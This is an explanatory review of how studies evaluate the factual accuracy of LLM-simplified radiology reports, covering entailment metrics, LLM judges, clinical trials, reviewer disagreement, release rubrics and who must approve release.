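Much of this work uses entailment models, which are smaller and cheaper to run than LLMs. An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither.

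Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, applied such models to news summaries. Their program compares every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. In their example, the entailment probabilities are:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
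| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simplest version of SummaC averages the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence, which gives 0.67 here. Without the third summary sentence, which the document doesn't support, the score would be 0.985. When the model compared the whole document with the whole summary in one step, it missed the unsupported sentence and gave an entailment probability of 0.91.

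On six sets of news summaries, this version had a balanced accuracy of 72.1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would give 50%. A trained version that uses all the values in each column, not only the highest, reached 74.4%.

Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli (2024), in *FENICE*, split the summary into claims before comparing it with the source. Each comparison gets this score:

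claim score = probability of entailment − probability of contradiction

FENICE scores each claim in a summary against the best-matching sentence in the source. If the score is below 0.8, it also checks the claim against five-sentence passages and the whole document, and keeps the highest score. It then averages the scores of all the claims. Using longer passages raised balanced accuracy on news by about 10 points, because a summary often combines facts from several sentences.

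FENICE keeps each claim's highest score across passages, which can hide a contradiction in a long report. Suppose the radiologist rules out a pleural effusion near the start and the lay version says there is fluid. The claim might score −0.95 against the passage that mentions the effusion, but about 0 against a later passage about the spine, which neither supports nor contradicts it. FENICE keeps the 0, so the reversed finding scores no worse than a harmless explanation. In a report of five sentences or fewer, FENICE uses the whole text as the passage, so the contradiction should lower the score.

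SummaC and FENICE measure only whether the original report supports the simplified text, so a hospital would have to run the comparison again with the texts swapped to find omissions.

### What retrieved definitions did to the scores

Evgin and colleagues applied both methods to lay radiology reports. They set aside 5,000 reports from the BioLaySumm contest data for testing and compared a very small version of Qwen 3.5 (0.8 billion parameters) with BioBART, a model trained on biomedical text.

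The team tried to help the models in two ways. One was to extract the medical terms from the report and add them to the prompt. The other was to look up medical terms on Wikipedia and add the first sentence of each article as a definition. For Qwen 3.5 without further training, the results were:

| Prompt | BERTScore | SummaC | FENICE | CheXbert-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 0.915 | 0.578 | 0.321 | 0.892 |
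| With extracted terms | 0.918 | 0.603 | 0.413 | 0.894 |
| With retrieved definitions | 0.909 | 0.586 | 0.174 | 0.889 |
| With terms and definitions | 0.865 | 0.542 | 0.051 | 0.814 |
| With one example report | 0.908 | 0.657 | 0.203 | 0.898 |

The definitions lowered BERTScore by only 0.006, a change a department would probably ignore, but they lowered FENICE by almost half. When the researchers read some of the output, they found that the search had sometimes returned an article about another meaning of the same word. A search for "mass", for example, might return the physics article. They concluded that some of this material had ended up in the lay versions.

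The drop in FENICE from 0.321 to 0.174 doesn't show how much of the added material was false. Even a correct definition scores about 0 if it isn't in the original report, which lowers the average. If the existing claims had kept their scores, the model would have had to add about 0.84 such claims for each existing one to cause the whole drop. That would have made the lay versions much longer and probably changed ROUGE, which stayed at about 0.357. Some of the existing claims therefore probably lost support as well.

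The last row is another reason for caution, because it shows that FENICE can evidently change a lot for reasons unrelated to retrieval. Adding one example report to the prompt, without any definitions, lowered the score to 0.203, while three examples raised it to 0.402. The low score with retrieval was a good reason to read the lay versions, but only reading them revealed the wrong Wikipedia articles.

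### When SummaC and FENICE disagree

SummaC missed the problem with the definitions and even rose slightly. The two scores disagreed more sharply after Evgin and colleagues had trained the models on the contest data:

| Trained system | SummaC | FENICE | CheXbert-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.675 | 0.416 | 0.892 |
| Qwen 3.5 with extracted terms | 0.308 | 0.553 | 0.890 |
| BioBART | 0.613 | 0.663 | 0.934 |
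| BioBART with terms and definitions | 0.614 | 0.293 | 0.906 |

Adding the extracted terms to Qwen's prompt cut its SummaC score by more than half but raised its FENICE score by a third, so a hospital's decision to keep the terms would depend on which metric it used. For BioBART, adding terms and definitions left the SummaC score unchanged and cut the FENICE score by more than half.

Evgin and colleagues don't explain the disagreement. The scores may disagree because SummaC works with whole sentences, so it can reject a lay sentence that combines findings from two original sentences, while FENICE splits the sentence and finds support for each part. But the average reading grade of Qwen's output fell from 10.6 to 7.7 when it received the terms, which suggests shorter sentences, so this may not be the reason. The study had no clinicians' ratings to show which score was more accurate.

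These averages over 5,000 reports show that a passing score from either method is weak evidence that a lay version is faithful, though they don't show how many versions each method would have rejected. Both methods are more useful for finding the sentence or claim with the least support, which a clinician can then read.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the entailment model is a weak point. They compared the one FENICE uses with Jev, a commercial model that answers set questions with probabilities. The test data were 100 pairs of professional chest X-ray reports in which radiologists had counted the errors. Both models worked from the same claims and formula. The table gives the rank correlation with the radiologists' counts, where 1 means an identical order.

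| Method | All errors | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.573 | 0.346 |
| Entailment model used in FENICE | 0.337 | 0.162 |
| Number of findings in the two reports | 0.288 | 0.123 |

The entailment model did only slightly better than counting the findings, which works to some extent because longer reports have more room for errors. Lay versions may be even harder to check, since the model also has to match "fluid around your lungs" with "pleural effusion".

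Jev did much better in a separate test of negation, detecting findings changed from present to absent with an AUROC of 0.977. Checking single statements can therefore catch reversals that whole-text similarity often misses, provided that the model handles medical language well.

### Correct explanations that look like inventions

Good lay versions of a report include explanations that the original usually lacks. Laban and colleagues call a summary that adds true background "accurate but inconsistent". An entailment check can't distinguish an explanation such as "A CT scan uses X-rays to build up a detailed picture" from an invented diagnosis, because the original supports neither.

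A large share of plain-language text is explanation that doesn't appear in the original. For *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) had annotators label the sentences in 200 plain-language summaries of medical research. The annotators classed 44% of the sentences as explanations, and about two-thirds of those had no matching sentence in the research abstract.

PlainQAFact handles explanations separately, and it checks facts with questions:

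1. A classifier labels each sentence as a simplification of the source or an explanation.
2. One model picks out a key phrase from the sentence, and another writes a question that the phrase answers.
3. A question-answering model answers the question from the source. For explanations, it can also use passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.
4. The program compares the two answers using BERTScore.

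If the lay version contains "There is a small spot in your left lung", the key phrase might be "left lung" and the question "Where is the small spot?" The original report would give the same answer. If the lay version had "right lung" instead, the answers would differ, but BERTScore could still give them a high score because the phrases are similar. One wrong word should still be easier to detect in a two-word answer than in an 80-word report.

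You and Guo tested the method on true summaries and on copies into which GPT-4o had introduced errors. With the abstract alone, the AUROC was 0.948 for simplifications and 0.727 for explanations. Adding the reference works raised the AUROC for explanations to 0.810, still well below the score for simplifications.

The classifier is a weak point because people also find the distinction difficult, and the annotators agreed on it only modestly (kappa 0.43). A mistake could be dangerous in a radiology report. If the classifier treated "The spot is a scar from an old infection" as an explanation, the program might find a textbook passage confirming that infections can leave scars in the lung, even though the radiologist did not diagnose the spot as such a scar. A safer rule would be to check every statement about the patient against the original report and use textbooks only for general statements.

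PlainQAFact also did worse on a third dataset, in which LLMs had written the summaries. Its AUROC was 0.661, compared with 0.825 for SummaC. You and Guo blame unreliable labels and the small number of false summaries, 33 out of 207. The result is still relevant because a hospital would also be checking LLM-written text.

### How often LLM judges agree with radiologists

An LLM judge can do the whole check from written instructions, including rules that are hard to build into an entailment model, such as ignoring general definitions. The main question is how well its decisions match those of clinicians.

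*Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* describes a judge that compares professional reports. The researchers had 115 pairs, each with a junior radiologist's draft and the final report after a senior colleague's edits. A program extracted the medical terms from both, and the LLM Llama 3.1 decided whether each shared term had the same meaning in context. The score was:

score = matched ÷ (matched + 1.5 × mismatched + 2 × missing + surplus)

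Mismatched terms occur in both reports with different meanings, missing terms only in the final report, and surplus terms only in the draft. After rounding to a whole number out of 10, the scores compared with radiologists' scores as follows:

| Method | Exact agreement | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 with extracted terms | 67% | 93% |
| Share of words in common | 57% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 43% | 90% |

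Every method, including simple word counting, had high agreement within one point, so the 93% is less impressive than it looks. The 67% is a clearer improvement, although the team had adjusted the weights partly to fit the radiologists' scores.

A single serious error still has little effect on the score from either version of the judge. When one negation was changed, the average score Llama itself assigned fell only from 9.7 to 8.7. The formula would give 0.91 (16 ÷ 17.5) to a report with 16 matched terms and one reversed finding. The method would also need changes for lay versions, because it would count "effusion" as missing and "fluid" as surplus.

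*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia et al., 2025) tested LLM judges on 190 simplified radiology impressions, which radiologists graded on a four-level scale from no risk to high risk. The researchers had prompted an LLM to introduce errors of varying severity, so the set contained many more bad texts than a hospital would normally see. GPT-4o's F1 for choosing the right level was 0.587 and Claude Sonnet 4's was 0.583, well above the 0.25 or so expected from guessing.

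The LLM judges were better at separating safe from unsafe texts. Across the six medical tasks in the study, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 83.5% and a specificity of 86.1%. If 9 in 1,000 lay versions were unsafe, in line with Alabed and colleagues' pooled rate for clinically significant errors, a judge with that sensitivity and specificity would flag seven or eight of them, along with about 138 safe ones.

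A more recent study gives less reason for confidence. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, changed terms in the original impressions or removed whole points, then had six LLMs write lay versions. GPT-5, acting as the judge, first listed each finding's condition, location, severity and certainty, then used the lists to assess the lay version. Two radiology residents rated 105 cases in the same way. The table gives the agreement as macro-F1, which weights each possible answer equally.

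| Question | GPT-5 with each resident | Between the residents |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lay version keep the unaltered facts? | 0.52 and 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Did it keep the degree of certainty? | 0.54 and 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Did it reflect the altered terms? | 0.61 and 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Did it invent anything? | 0.52 and 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Overall | 0.55 and 0.56 | 0.53 |

Paschali and colleagues point out that GPT-5 agreed with the residents about as well as the residents agreed with each other. But on three of the four questions, agreement was barely above chance. Those questions have only two possible answers, so two raters answering at random, each giving "yes" half the time, would have an expected macro-F1 of 0.5. The results are clearer for the question about altered terms, which had three possible answers and a chance score of about 0.33.

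The physicians in Aali and colleagues' study agreed with each other much more than the residents in the later study did, possibly because many of the errors were severe. The residents had to decide whether small changes counted as errors. Researchers can't show that an LLM judge is accurate on small changes until clinicians agree on which ones are errors.

Some of the study's findings about lay versions are still useful. According to GPT-5, lay versions written by the smaller GPT-5-mini failed to reflect 8.1% of altered disease terms, but 23.7% of altered anatomical terms and 22.3% of altered certainty terms. In 24 of 46 cases, the changes GPT-5 detected did not include the word "suspicious".

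The researchers also categorized 100 invented details in the lay versions, each flagged by at least two of the three assessors. Forty-five were follow-up recommendations, and none was an invented body part. A department could therefore start by having a person check every recommendation that the original report doesn't support.

The judge's instructions also gave GPT-5 no way to report that a lay version made a firm finding sound doubtful. GPT-5 could answer only that the lay version had increased or preserved certainty.

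*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities and Anatomies* (2026) found that LLM judges misjudged the number of errors in professional reports, especially when several findings were missing, though their scores could still correlate with experts' scores. This difficulty with omissions is another reason to have the judge go through the original one finding at a time instead of asking for an overall verdict.

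Choosing the better of two texts may be easier. In *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with radiologists about which patient-education materials were better 79.1% of the time, while the radiologists agreed with each other 85.1% of the time. Such comparisons could help a department choose a system, but the better of two lay versions may still be unsafe.

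### Mistakes that the writer and the judge share

*Two-Pronged Human Evaluation of ChatGPT Self-Correction in Radiology Report Simplification* (Yang, Cherian and Vucetic, 2024) describes an early experiment in which ChatGPT-3.5 simplified 40 sentences from radiology reports. Two other copies of the model commented on the result, one in the role of a radiologist and the other in the role of a patient. A fourth copy summarized the comments and decided whether another attempt was needed.

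A real radiologist rated the sentences from 1 to 5. With a basic prompt, self-correction raised simplicity from 3.1 to 4.2, but correctness slipped from 4.73 to 4.65 and completeness from 4.90 to 4.68. With a prompt that asked the model to reason before answering, correctness rose from 4.50 to 4.63. The radiologist found eight factual errors in the 80 self-corrected sentences, including these four:

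| Original | Self-corrected version | Radiologist's objection |
|---|---|---|
| "probably simple cysts" | "fluid-filled sacs, called cysts" | The original was not definite |
| "Atrophic kidneys" | Kidneys that "are not functioning well" | A CT scan can't show this |
| "Status post hysterectomy" | "in the recovery phase" | The surgery was at some time in the past |
| "calcified granulomata" | "hardened clusters of immune cells" | They are not immune cells |

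The simulated radiologist did not prevent any of these errors. Yang and colleagues noticed that the writer sometimes invented things when responding to the comments. The last objection is debatable, since textbooks usually define a granuloma as a cluster of immune cells. The radiologist may have meant that a calcified one is an old scar. This sentence might have passed a check against a textbook.

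ChatGPT-3.5 is very old, but stronger models can have the same problem. In Zhao and colleagues' loop, GPT-4o reviewed its own translations and still changed "could represent" to "most likely".

Using a different model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the text. In Paschali and colleagues' study, GPT-5 rated GPT-5-mini's lay versions the most faithful, while a second judge, Google's MedGemma, rated its own highest, a preference the researchers consider marginal. But the judges also disagreed about Qwen 3, another of the six models that wrote lay versions. MedGemma placed it among the three most faithful, while GPT-5 judged fewer than half of its lay versions faithful when terms had been altered. The researchers chose GPT-5 as the main judge because it had not written any of the lay versions, but it comes from the same company as GPT-5-mini and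 may share some of its errors.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 lay versions contain an error. A judge that misses 20% of errors would approve 10 of those 50. If the judge misreads many of the same phrases as the model that wrote the lay versions, it might miss 60% of that model's errors and approve 30. Testing the judge on planted errors wouldn't reveal the higher miss rate, because planted errors are not the ones that the model tends to make.

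You and Guo found that GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.992 when judging summaries in which it had planted the errors itself, but 0.757 on summaries written by a range of LLMs. The unreliable labels in the second set may account for part of the gap. A hospital should therefore test a judge on errors that clinicians have found in the output of the hospital's own system, as well as on planted errors.

The prompt can also require the judge to quote the passage that supports each claim. A simple program can then check that the quotation appears in the original, which would expose any that the judge invented. The judge could still quote "likely benign" in support of "harmless", but a clinician who saw the two side by side would quickly spot the mistake.

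## Radiologists' review of simplified reports before patients see them

An LLM judge can flag a doubtful sentence for a clinician, but someone still has to decide whether the patient gets the text. Radiologists had to review every lay version in a trial at the Technical University of Munich, reported in *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (Prucker, Bressem and colleagues, 2025).

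### The Munich trial

The team enrolled 200 adults with cancer who came for restaging, a repeat CT scan that shows whether the cancer has grown, shrunk or spread. Staff assigned patients alternately to receive either the standard report or a version simplified by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with 100 patients in each group. The hospital ran the model on its own computers, according to ecancer's *AI helps cancer patients better understand CT reports*. In one report, Llama changed "A small pericardial effusion is noted" to "The report notes a small amount of fluid around your heart."

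Patients read the simplified reports in a median of 2 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for the standard reports, and the average Flesch–Kincaid grade fell from 13.7 to 8.9. They also answered nine questions on seven-point scales about mental effort, comprehension and their view of the report. For comprehension, the adjusted odds ratio in favor of the simplified reports was 13.3. If half the patients with standard reports gave a high rating, that ratio would mean that about 93% of those with simplified reports did.

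The design probably makes the simplified reports look somewhat better than they are. Alternate assignment lets staff predict which group the next patient will join, and the patients knew which kind of report they had. Patients also rated their own comprehension rather than taking a test.

Radiologists then assessed the simplified reports for errors:

| Reports with a problem, out of 100 | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Total |
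|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Omission | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Inappropriate addition | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The trial's breakdown shows that four simplified reports had a severe factual error and four had a severe omission, each 4% of all the simplified reports. The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports—but Errors Are Possible* (2025) gives the overall rates of factual errors and omissions and adds "4% of which were severe in both cases", which could be misread as 4% of the faulty reports.

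Some reports may have had both, so between four and eight of the 100 had at least one severe error. Even 4% is well above the pooled rate of 0.9% that Alabed and colleagues reported for clinically significant errors. But the sample is small, and four in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%.

The radiologists probably counted the errors in Llama's drafts, because Prucker and colleagues attribute the counts to the radiologists' mandatory review. In that case, the radiologists had a chance to correct the errors before any patient saw them, but the trial doesn't show how many errors remained after the review. If they instead counted errors in texts that had already passed the review, the figures show how many errors the reviewers missed.

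### Why error rates differ between studies

In *ChatGPT makes medicine easy to swallow*, one of the earliest studies of this kind, Jeblick, Schachtner and colleagues asked the December 15, 2022 version of ChatGPT to explain three radiology reports to a child, 15 times each. Radiologists then rated the simplified reports for factual correctness, completeness and potential harm. Repeating the prompt was useful because ChatGPT wrote a different text each time, but three reports contain few findings that it could get wrong.

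Later studies addressed similar questions but tallied the results differently. Salam, Kravchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 makes cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports easy to understand*, had two experts mark faulty sentences in lay versions of heart MRI reports. Proff, Salam and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, had three models simplify 60 invented German reports and two radiologists review the results together. In *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline*, radiologists checked simplified CT reports for 100 patients with colorectal cancer. *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* involved 20 physicians but only ten reports.

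| Lay versions | Unit | What the reviewers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart MRI, GPT-4 | Sentences | Incorrect or missing information | 1.1% |
| Mixed reports, GPT-4o | Reports | Critical error | 0% |
| Mixed reports, Llama 3 | Reports | Critical error | 8.3% |
| Mixed reports, Mixtral | Reports | Critical error | 10% |
| Breast imaging, ChatGPT-4 | Ratings | "Potentially misleading" | 10.5% |
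| Colorectal cancer CT | Reports | Missing finding that matters clinically | 0% |
| Colorectal cancer CT | Reports | Missing minor finding | 39% |

The heart MRI error rate is low partly because it is calculated per sentence. The study reports it as 0.01%, but 25 of 2,252 sentences is 1.1%. One expert marked 9 sentences as faulty (0.4%) and the other marked 15 (0.7%), so the total seems to add their marks together. At those two rates, if errors were independent, about 8% or 13% of 20-sentence lay versions would contain at least one.

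Most of the experts' marks were for misinterpreted medical terms, and GPT-4 usually made the finding sound milder. In one report, it described a heart wall up to 19 millimeters thick, well above normal, as "a bit thick".

In the breast-imaging study, 20 physicians each judged the same ten texts, and they rated a text "potentially misleading" in 21 of the 200 judgments (10.5%). A hospital could fix or withhold a single text that drew nearly all the objections, but if the objections were spread evenly, about two of the 20 physicians would have objected to each text, which would suggest that they had different standards. The physicians found no major errors, such as a missing side or a wrong BI-RADS category (the standard grade of suspicion for breast cancer), yet they rated the texts "correct" or better only 72% of the time. ChatGPT-4 had to fit each report into 50 words, which made some omissions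 almost inevitable.

In the colorectal cancer study, the omission rate depended on what counted as an omission. The radiologists found that none of the 100 lay versions left out a cancer finding or anything that called for action, but 39 left out something minor, such as a kidney cyst or changes after surgery. A hospital could therefore accurately report an omission rate of 0% or 39%. The line between minor and important omissions is also debatable, because six of the 39 left out incidental lung lesions, and colorectal cancer often spreads to the lungs.

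Severity scales raise the same difficulty. Proff and colleagues counted an error as critical if it could harm the patient. Their examples were describing a cancer that had spread to the liver as one that started there, pointing to a different disease, and making the disease sound worse. They don't list omissions, which accounted for half the severe problems in the Munich study, or findings that sound too mild, which were the main complaint about the heart MRI reports. A broader definition might have produced higher rates of critical errors for all three models.

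GPT-4o made no critical errors in 60 reports, but its true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Llama 3 made critical errors in five reports. An exact test of this difference gives a p-value of about 0.06, compared with the published 0.025, so GPT-4o's advantage is less certain than reported. The original reports averaged only 56 words, far fewer than a typical cancer CT report, so the models had fewer chances to make errors.

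The largest of these recent studies used 500 reports on brain MRIs, spine MRIs and head CTs. GPT-4o simplified them to a middle-school reading level, and two neuroradiologists independently looked for omissions, invented content and imprecise wording. Mass General Brigham's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy* calls the rate of clinically relevant errors low but gives no number or definition, so the result is hard to compare with the others.

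The wording of a question can affect how radiologists rate a simplified report. In the test of OpenAI's o1 on emergency reports that AuntMinnie describes, three radiologists made 90 assessments. They considered the lay version useful to patients in 89, but "very" or "extremely" accurate in 69. In the lung cancer part of *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging*, radiologists rated short summaries as more complete than full-length simplifications of the same reports. A summary would normally contain fewer of the original's findings, so the radiologists may have been judging whether it contained what a patient needs.

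### How far reviewers agree

Proff and colleagues' two radiologists gave a joint verdict, which provides a single rate but doesn't show whether they disagreed. Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but not fail-safe*, measured disagreement between reviewers directly. They translated 310 German radiology reports into English with the program DeepL. The translations were still in professional language rather than lay language, but the reviewers had a similar task of comparing two texts for changes in meaning. For example, a German word for increased hardening of bone was translated as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system.

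Eight radiologists, six of them still in training, scored the same 30 translations from 1 to 5. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.078, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The share of translations that needed review therefore depended on the rule:

| Rule | Share rated poor or unusable |
|---|---|
| One reader's rating, averaged over all 520 ratings | 11% |
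| At least two of eight readers, 30 shared reports | 27% |
| At least one of eight readers, 30 shared reports | 60% |

If a text counts as faulty when any reader objects to it, a study with more readers will find more faulty texts, even if the texts are no worse. A hospital with one reviewer per report can expect a result closer to the one in the top row.

The same radiologists also corrected the translations, and their corrected versions were very similar, with an average BLEU of 83 out of 100. Seibold and colleagues conclude that experts agree more on which words to change than on how bad a text is. The BLEU figure overstates this agreement, because everyone started from the same translation and left most of it unchanged. In practice, corrections are still more useful than a score such as 3 out of 5, because they fix the text, for example by changing "harmless" to "probably harmless".

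### A rubric for deciding what to release

A hospital can reduce disagreement among reviewers by giving them all the same criteria. Armstrong and colleagues at Stanford developed a rubric for this with 19 participants, including laypeople, and published it in September 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Rubric safeguards patient-friendly AI-generated imaging reports*, the reviewer grades clarity, content, certainty, tone and verbosity from 1 to 3, where 1 means unsafe or unacceptable. A 1 in any category except verbosity bars release. Verbosity is exempt because a long-winded text may annoy the patient but is unlikely to cause harm.

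If a lay version of the invented nodule report reads well but leaves out the repeat CT scan, a reviewer might give it 1 for content and 3 for everything else. That total of 13 out of 15 would pass under a points system like Lee and colleagues', but the rule would still block the report's release if the reviewer noticed the omission.

To test the rubric, the team had ChatGPT-4.1 and Claude 4.0 write lay versions of varying quality, with a target grade for each attribute.

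| Raters | Texts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three laypeople and three radiologists from the research team | 60 reports | 0.87 between the two groups (alpha) |
| 12 other radiologists | Six pairs of reports | 0.65 among themselves (alpha) |
| 19 other laypeople | Six pairs of reports | 0.51 among themselves (alpha) |
| 80 other laypeople | 480 reports | 0.43 with the reference grades (kappa) |
| ChatGPT-5 | 480 reports | 0.44 with the reference grades (kappa) |

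Agreement was much higher within the research team than among outsiders, probably because the team knew the rubric well. A hospital that adopted the rubric would need to train its reviewers. The last two rows may also understate the raters' accuracy. The researchers set the reference grades in advance, so if an LLM was supposed to write a text with poor certainty but wrote a good one, a rater who graded it correctly would have disagreed with the reference.

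The raters also decided whether they personally would release each text. Their decisions matched the rule in 95.8% of assessments by the 12 radiologists, 91.2% by the group of 19 laypeople, and 73.5% by the group of 80 laypeople.

ChatGPT-5's grades led to the same release decision as the reference grades for 88.1% of the 480 reports, which leaves about 57 disagreements. How serious these are depends on how often ChatGPT-5's grades would have led to the release of an unsafe text. The agreement rate also needs to be compared with the share of texts that were safe. If 85% had been safe, releasing every text would have matched the reference decision 85% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues want further training and validation before anyone uses the rubric in a clinic.

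### Why patients' approval cannot replace review

Patients are the intended readers, so their opinion is the best evidence of whether a text is clear and considerate, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the text is faithful to the original report. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* (Horr, Walther and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from a hospital in Kiel, Germany.

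The researchers wrote a fictitious brain MRI report about a meningioma, a usually benign tumor of the membranes around the brain. The report also described several incidental findings, including an old infarction, an area of brain tissue that had died from a loss of blood supply. GPT-4o simplified the report, and two radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, checked whether the lay version kept its meaning and whether it added or omitted anything relevant.

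One hundred adults from the radiology waiting area each read one of the two versions, without knowing that AI was involved. Those who read the lay version gave it much higher ratings on five-point scales:

| Average rating | Lay version | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 4.00 | 2.17 |
| Tone and trust | 4.03 | 2.83 |
| Usability | 4.05 | 2.49 |
| Overall impression | 4.21 | 2.05 |

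Horr and colleagues did not test comprehension. They also found three changes in meaning that had survived the radiologists' review:

| Original | Lay version |
|---|---|
| A headache and a meningioma, with no stated link | The meningioma causes the headache |
| Unremarkable images of the arteries in the head | Normal blood supply to the brain |
| Thickened lining of a sinus | Mild chronic inflammation of the sinus |

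The headache error could affect a treatment decision, since a patient who blames the tumor may expect surgery to cure the pain. The statement about blood supply is falsely reassuring, particularly because the report also describes an old infarction. All 50 people in the lay-version group read these statements, and as a group they trusted their text more than the other participants trusted the accurate version. They were unlikely to notice the errors because each person saw only one version. Horr and colleagues caution that people can trust an easy-to-read text more than they should.

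Other studies show the same gap between readers' approval of simplified reports and radiologists' judgments of their accuracy. In Proff and colleagues' study, 21 laypeople rated GPT-4o's texts 4.4 out of 5 for understandability and Llama 3's 4.3. The difference was not significant, but radiologists found critical errors in five of Llama 3's texts and none of GPT-4o's. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, 98% of patients' responses expressed confidence in understanding the summaries, compared with 26% for the original reports, but radiologists judged that the summaries represented the findings very or extremely well in only 83% of ratings.

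Patients in the breast-imaging study preferred ChatGPT-4's text in 63.3% of comparisons. This varied little with the seriousness of the result, from 64.8% for normal scans to 62.4% for those most suspicious of cancer. A missing detail matters far more for the suspicious scans, but patients had no way to see what was missing.

Testing comprehension gives better evidence than asking for ratings. In an experiment with lung cancer screening results, online volunteers who read AI-generated summaries reported better understanding and more confidence about the next steps. According to *AI summaries clarify lung screening results*, some still chose the wrong next step when the result called for action. RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes how the 1,815 respondents also became more willing to wait for a scheduled appointment instead of calling their doctor the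 same day. This is helpful when the summary is right, but it could delay treatment when the summary wrongly reassures the patient.

### The cost of reading everything

The Munich and Kiel results together make a good case for mandatory review, because the LLM's errors can be severe and patients will seldom notice them. According to Yee's *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports*, Prucker and colleagues accept LLMs for preparing the text only if expert review continues.

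The main objection is the workload, which can be roughly estimated from Proff and colleagues' data. At 230 words a minute, their original reports took 15 seconds to read and GPT-4o's lay versions, which were nearly five times as long, took 71. A reviewer would need about 87 seconds to read both. For 1,000 reports a week, that comes to 24 hours of reading, before any comparing or correcting, and longer originals would take more.

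Whether this review is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. At the pooled rate of 0.9%, a reviewer would have to read for about 2 hours and 40 minutes to find each clinically significant error. At the Munich rate of 4% to 8% for severe errors, finding each one would take 18 to 36 minutes. Both estimates assume that the reviewer misses no errors.

Reviewers missed mistakes in the Kiel study, even though the two radiologists had only one report to check and were told specifically to look for additions. Someone checking hundreds of texts a week would probably do worse. In Lee and colleagues' study of reading levels, a radiologist gave the top score to a version of their own report that understated a neck injury. Such mistakes may be easier to overlook when the text reads smoothly.

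Horr and colleagues suggest more specific criteria for reviewers, who would explicitly check that the lay version keeps the meaning, preserves the radiologist's uncertainty and doesn't name causes that the original doesn't support. The last check might have caught the headache error. To catch omissions, a reviewer could also go through the original report one finding at a time, as an LLM judge can.

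### Letting automatic checks choose what to review

A department could reduce the workload by having a program select which texts a radiologist reads. Omnicuris, a medical education site, describes a version of this based on the Stanford rubric. An LLM grades every text, releases the low-risk ones immediately and sends borderline cases to a radiologist. The hypothetical check that flagged 151 of 1,000 lay versions would cut reading time from 24 hours to less than 4, but 14 faulty texts would reach patients without a radiologist having read them.

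Real checks may do worse than that hypothetical one. Seibold and colleagues tried to predict which of their 30 shared translations at least one radiologist had rated poor or unusable. The automatic methods, including two LLM judges, had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.65, and none was significantly better than guessing. When a translation needed two such ratings to count, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.79 and GPT-5.1 reached 0.77. These results are more promising, but only eight translations met the stricter standard, and newer models have since replaced both judges.

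Proff and colleagues suggest having different models check the same text and sending any disagreement to a clinician. They think a person should still fully review and sign off every text before a patient sees it, and that the automatic checks should reduce the number of errors that reach that person.

Automatic checks could also be used to help the reviewer read faster, rather than to decide what the reviewer can skip. Seibold and colleagues trained a model to highlight phrases that radiologists were likely to correct. Its AUROC was 0.73 for identifying phrases that at least six of the eight radiologists had changed. Nobody has yet tested whether the highlighting saves time, and reviewers might pay less attention to unmarked phrases.

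Random sampling requires even less work. RT Medical's *The ACR decided to explain AI before patients ask*, a software company's blog post, recommends it along with monitoring and audit trails, on the grounds that hospitals produce too many reports to review each one. Sampling can reveal a frequent problem, such as a new model that often drops recommendations, but it does little to protect individual patients. If a department read 50 of its 1,000 lay versions each week and 0.9% had a clinically significant error, it would find no such errors in about 64% of weeks.

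### Who has to approve release

In July 2026 the American College of Radiology announced a handout for patients, *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*. In it, the College explains that the radiologist's original report is the official medical record and that a summary may contain mistakes. Radiologists remain responsible for reading the images, and they and the healthcare team still manage the patient's care. The College doesn't require a radiologist to approve each summary, and it doesn't name anyone else who must.

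American rules on information blocking cover access to health records, not the checking of rewritten versions. Software that analyzes medical images generally needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration, but RT Medical says the category for software that only rewrites a finished report is much less defined. The company concludes that the hospital itself has to decide who reviews the summaries, how often, and what happens when one distorts a finding. It also claims that hospital networks often turn on automatic summaries without involving the radiologists who signed the reports.

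Researchers mostly recommend stricter practice than this. Proff and colleagues call for human sign-off on every text. The breast-imaging team wants a qualified radiologist to review summaries before release, though it expects less checking to be needed as models improve. A radiologist's approval is compulsory only if the hospital or another authority requires it. A hospital that requires approval can still release the original report immediately and add the lay version later, but some patients will have pasted the original into a chatbot by then.

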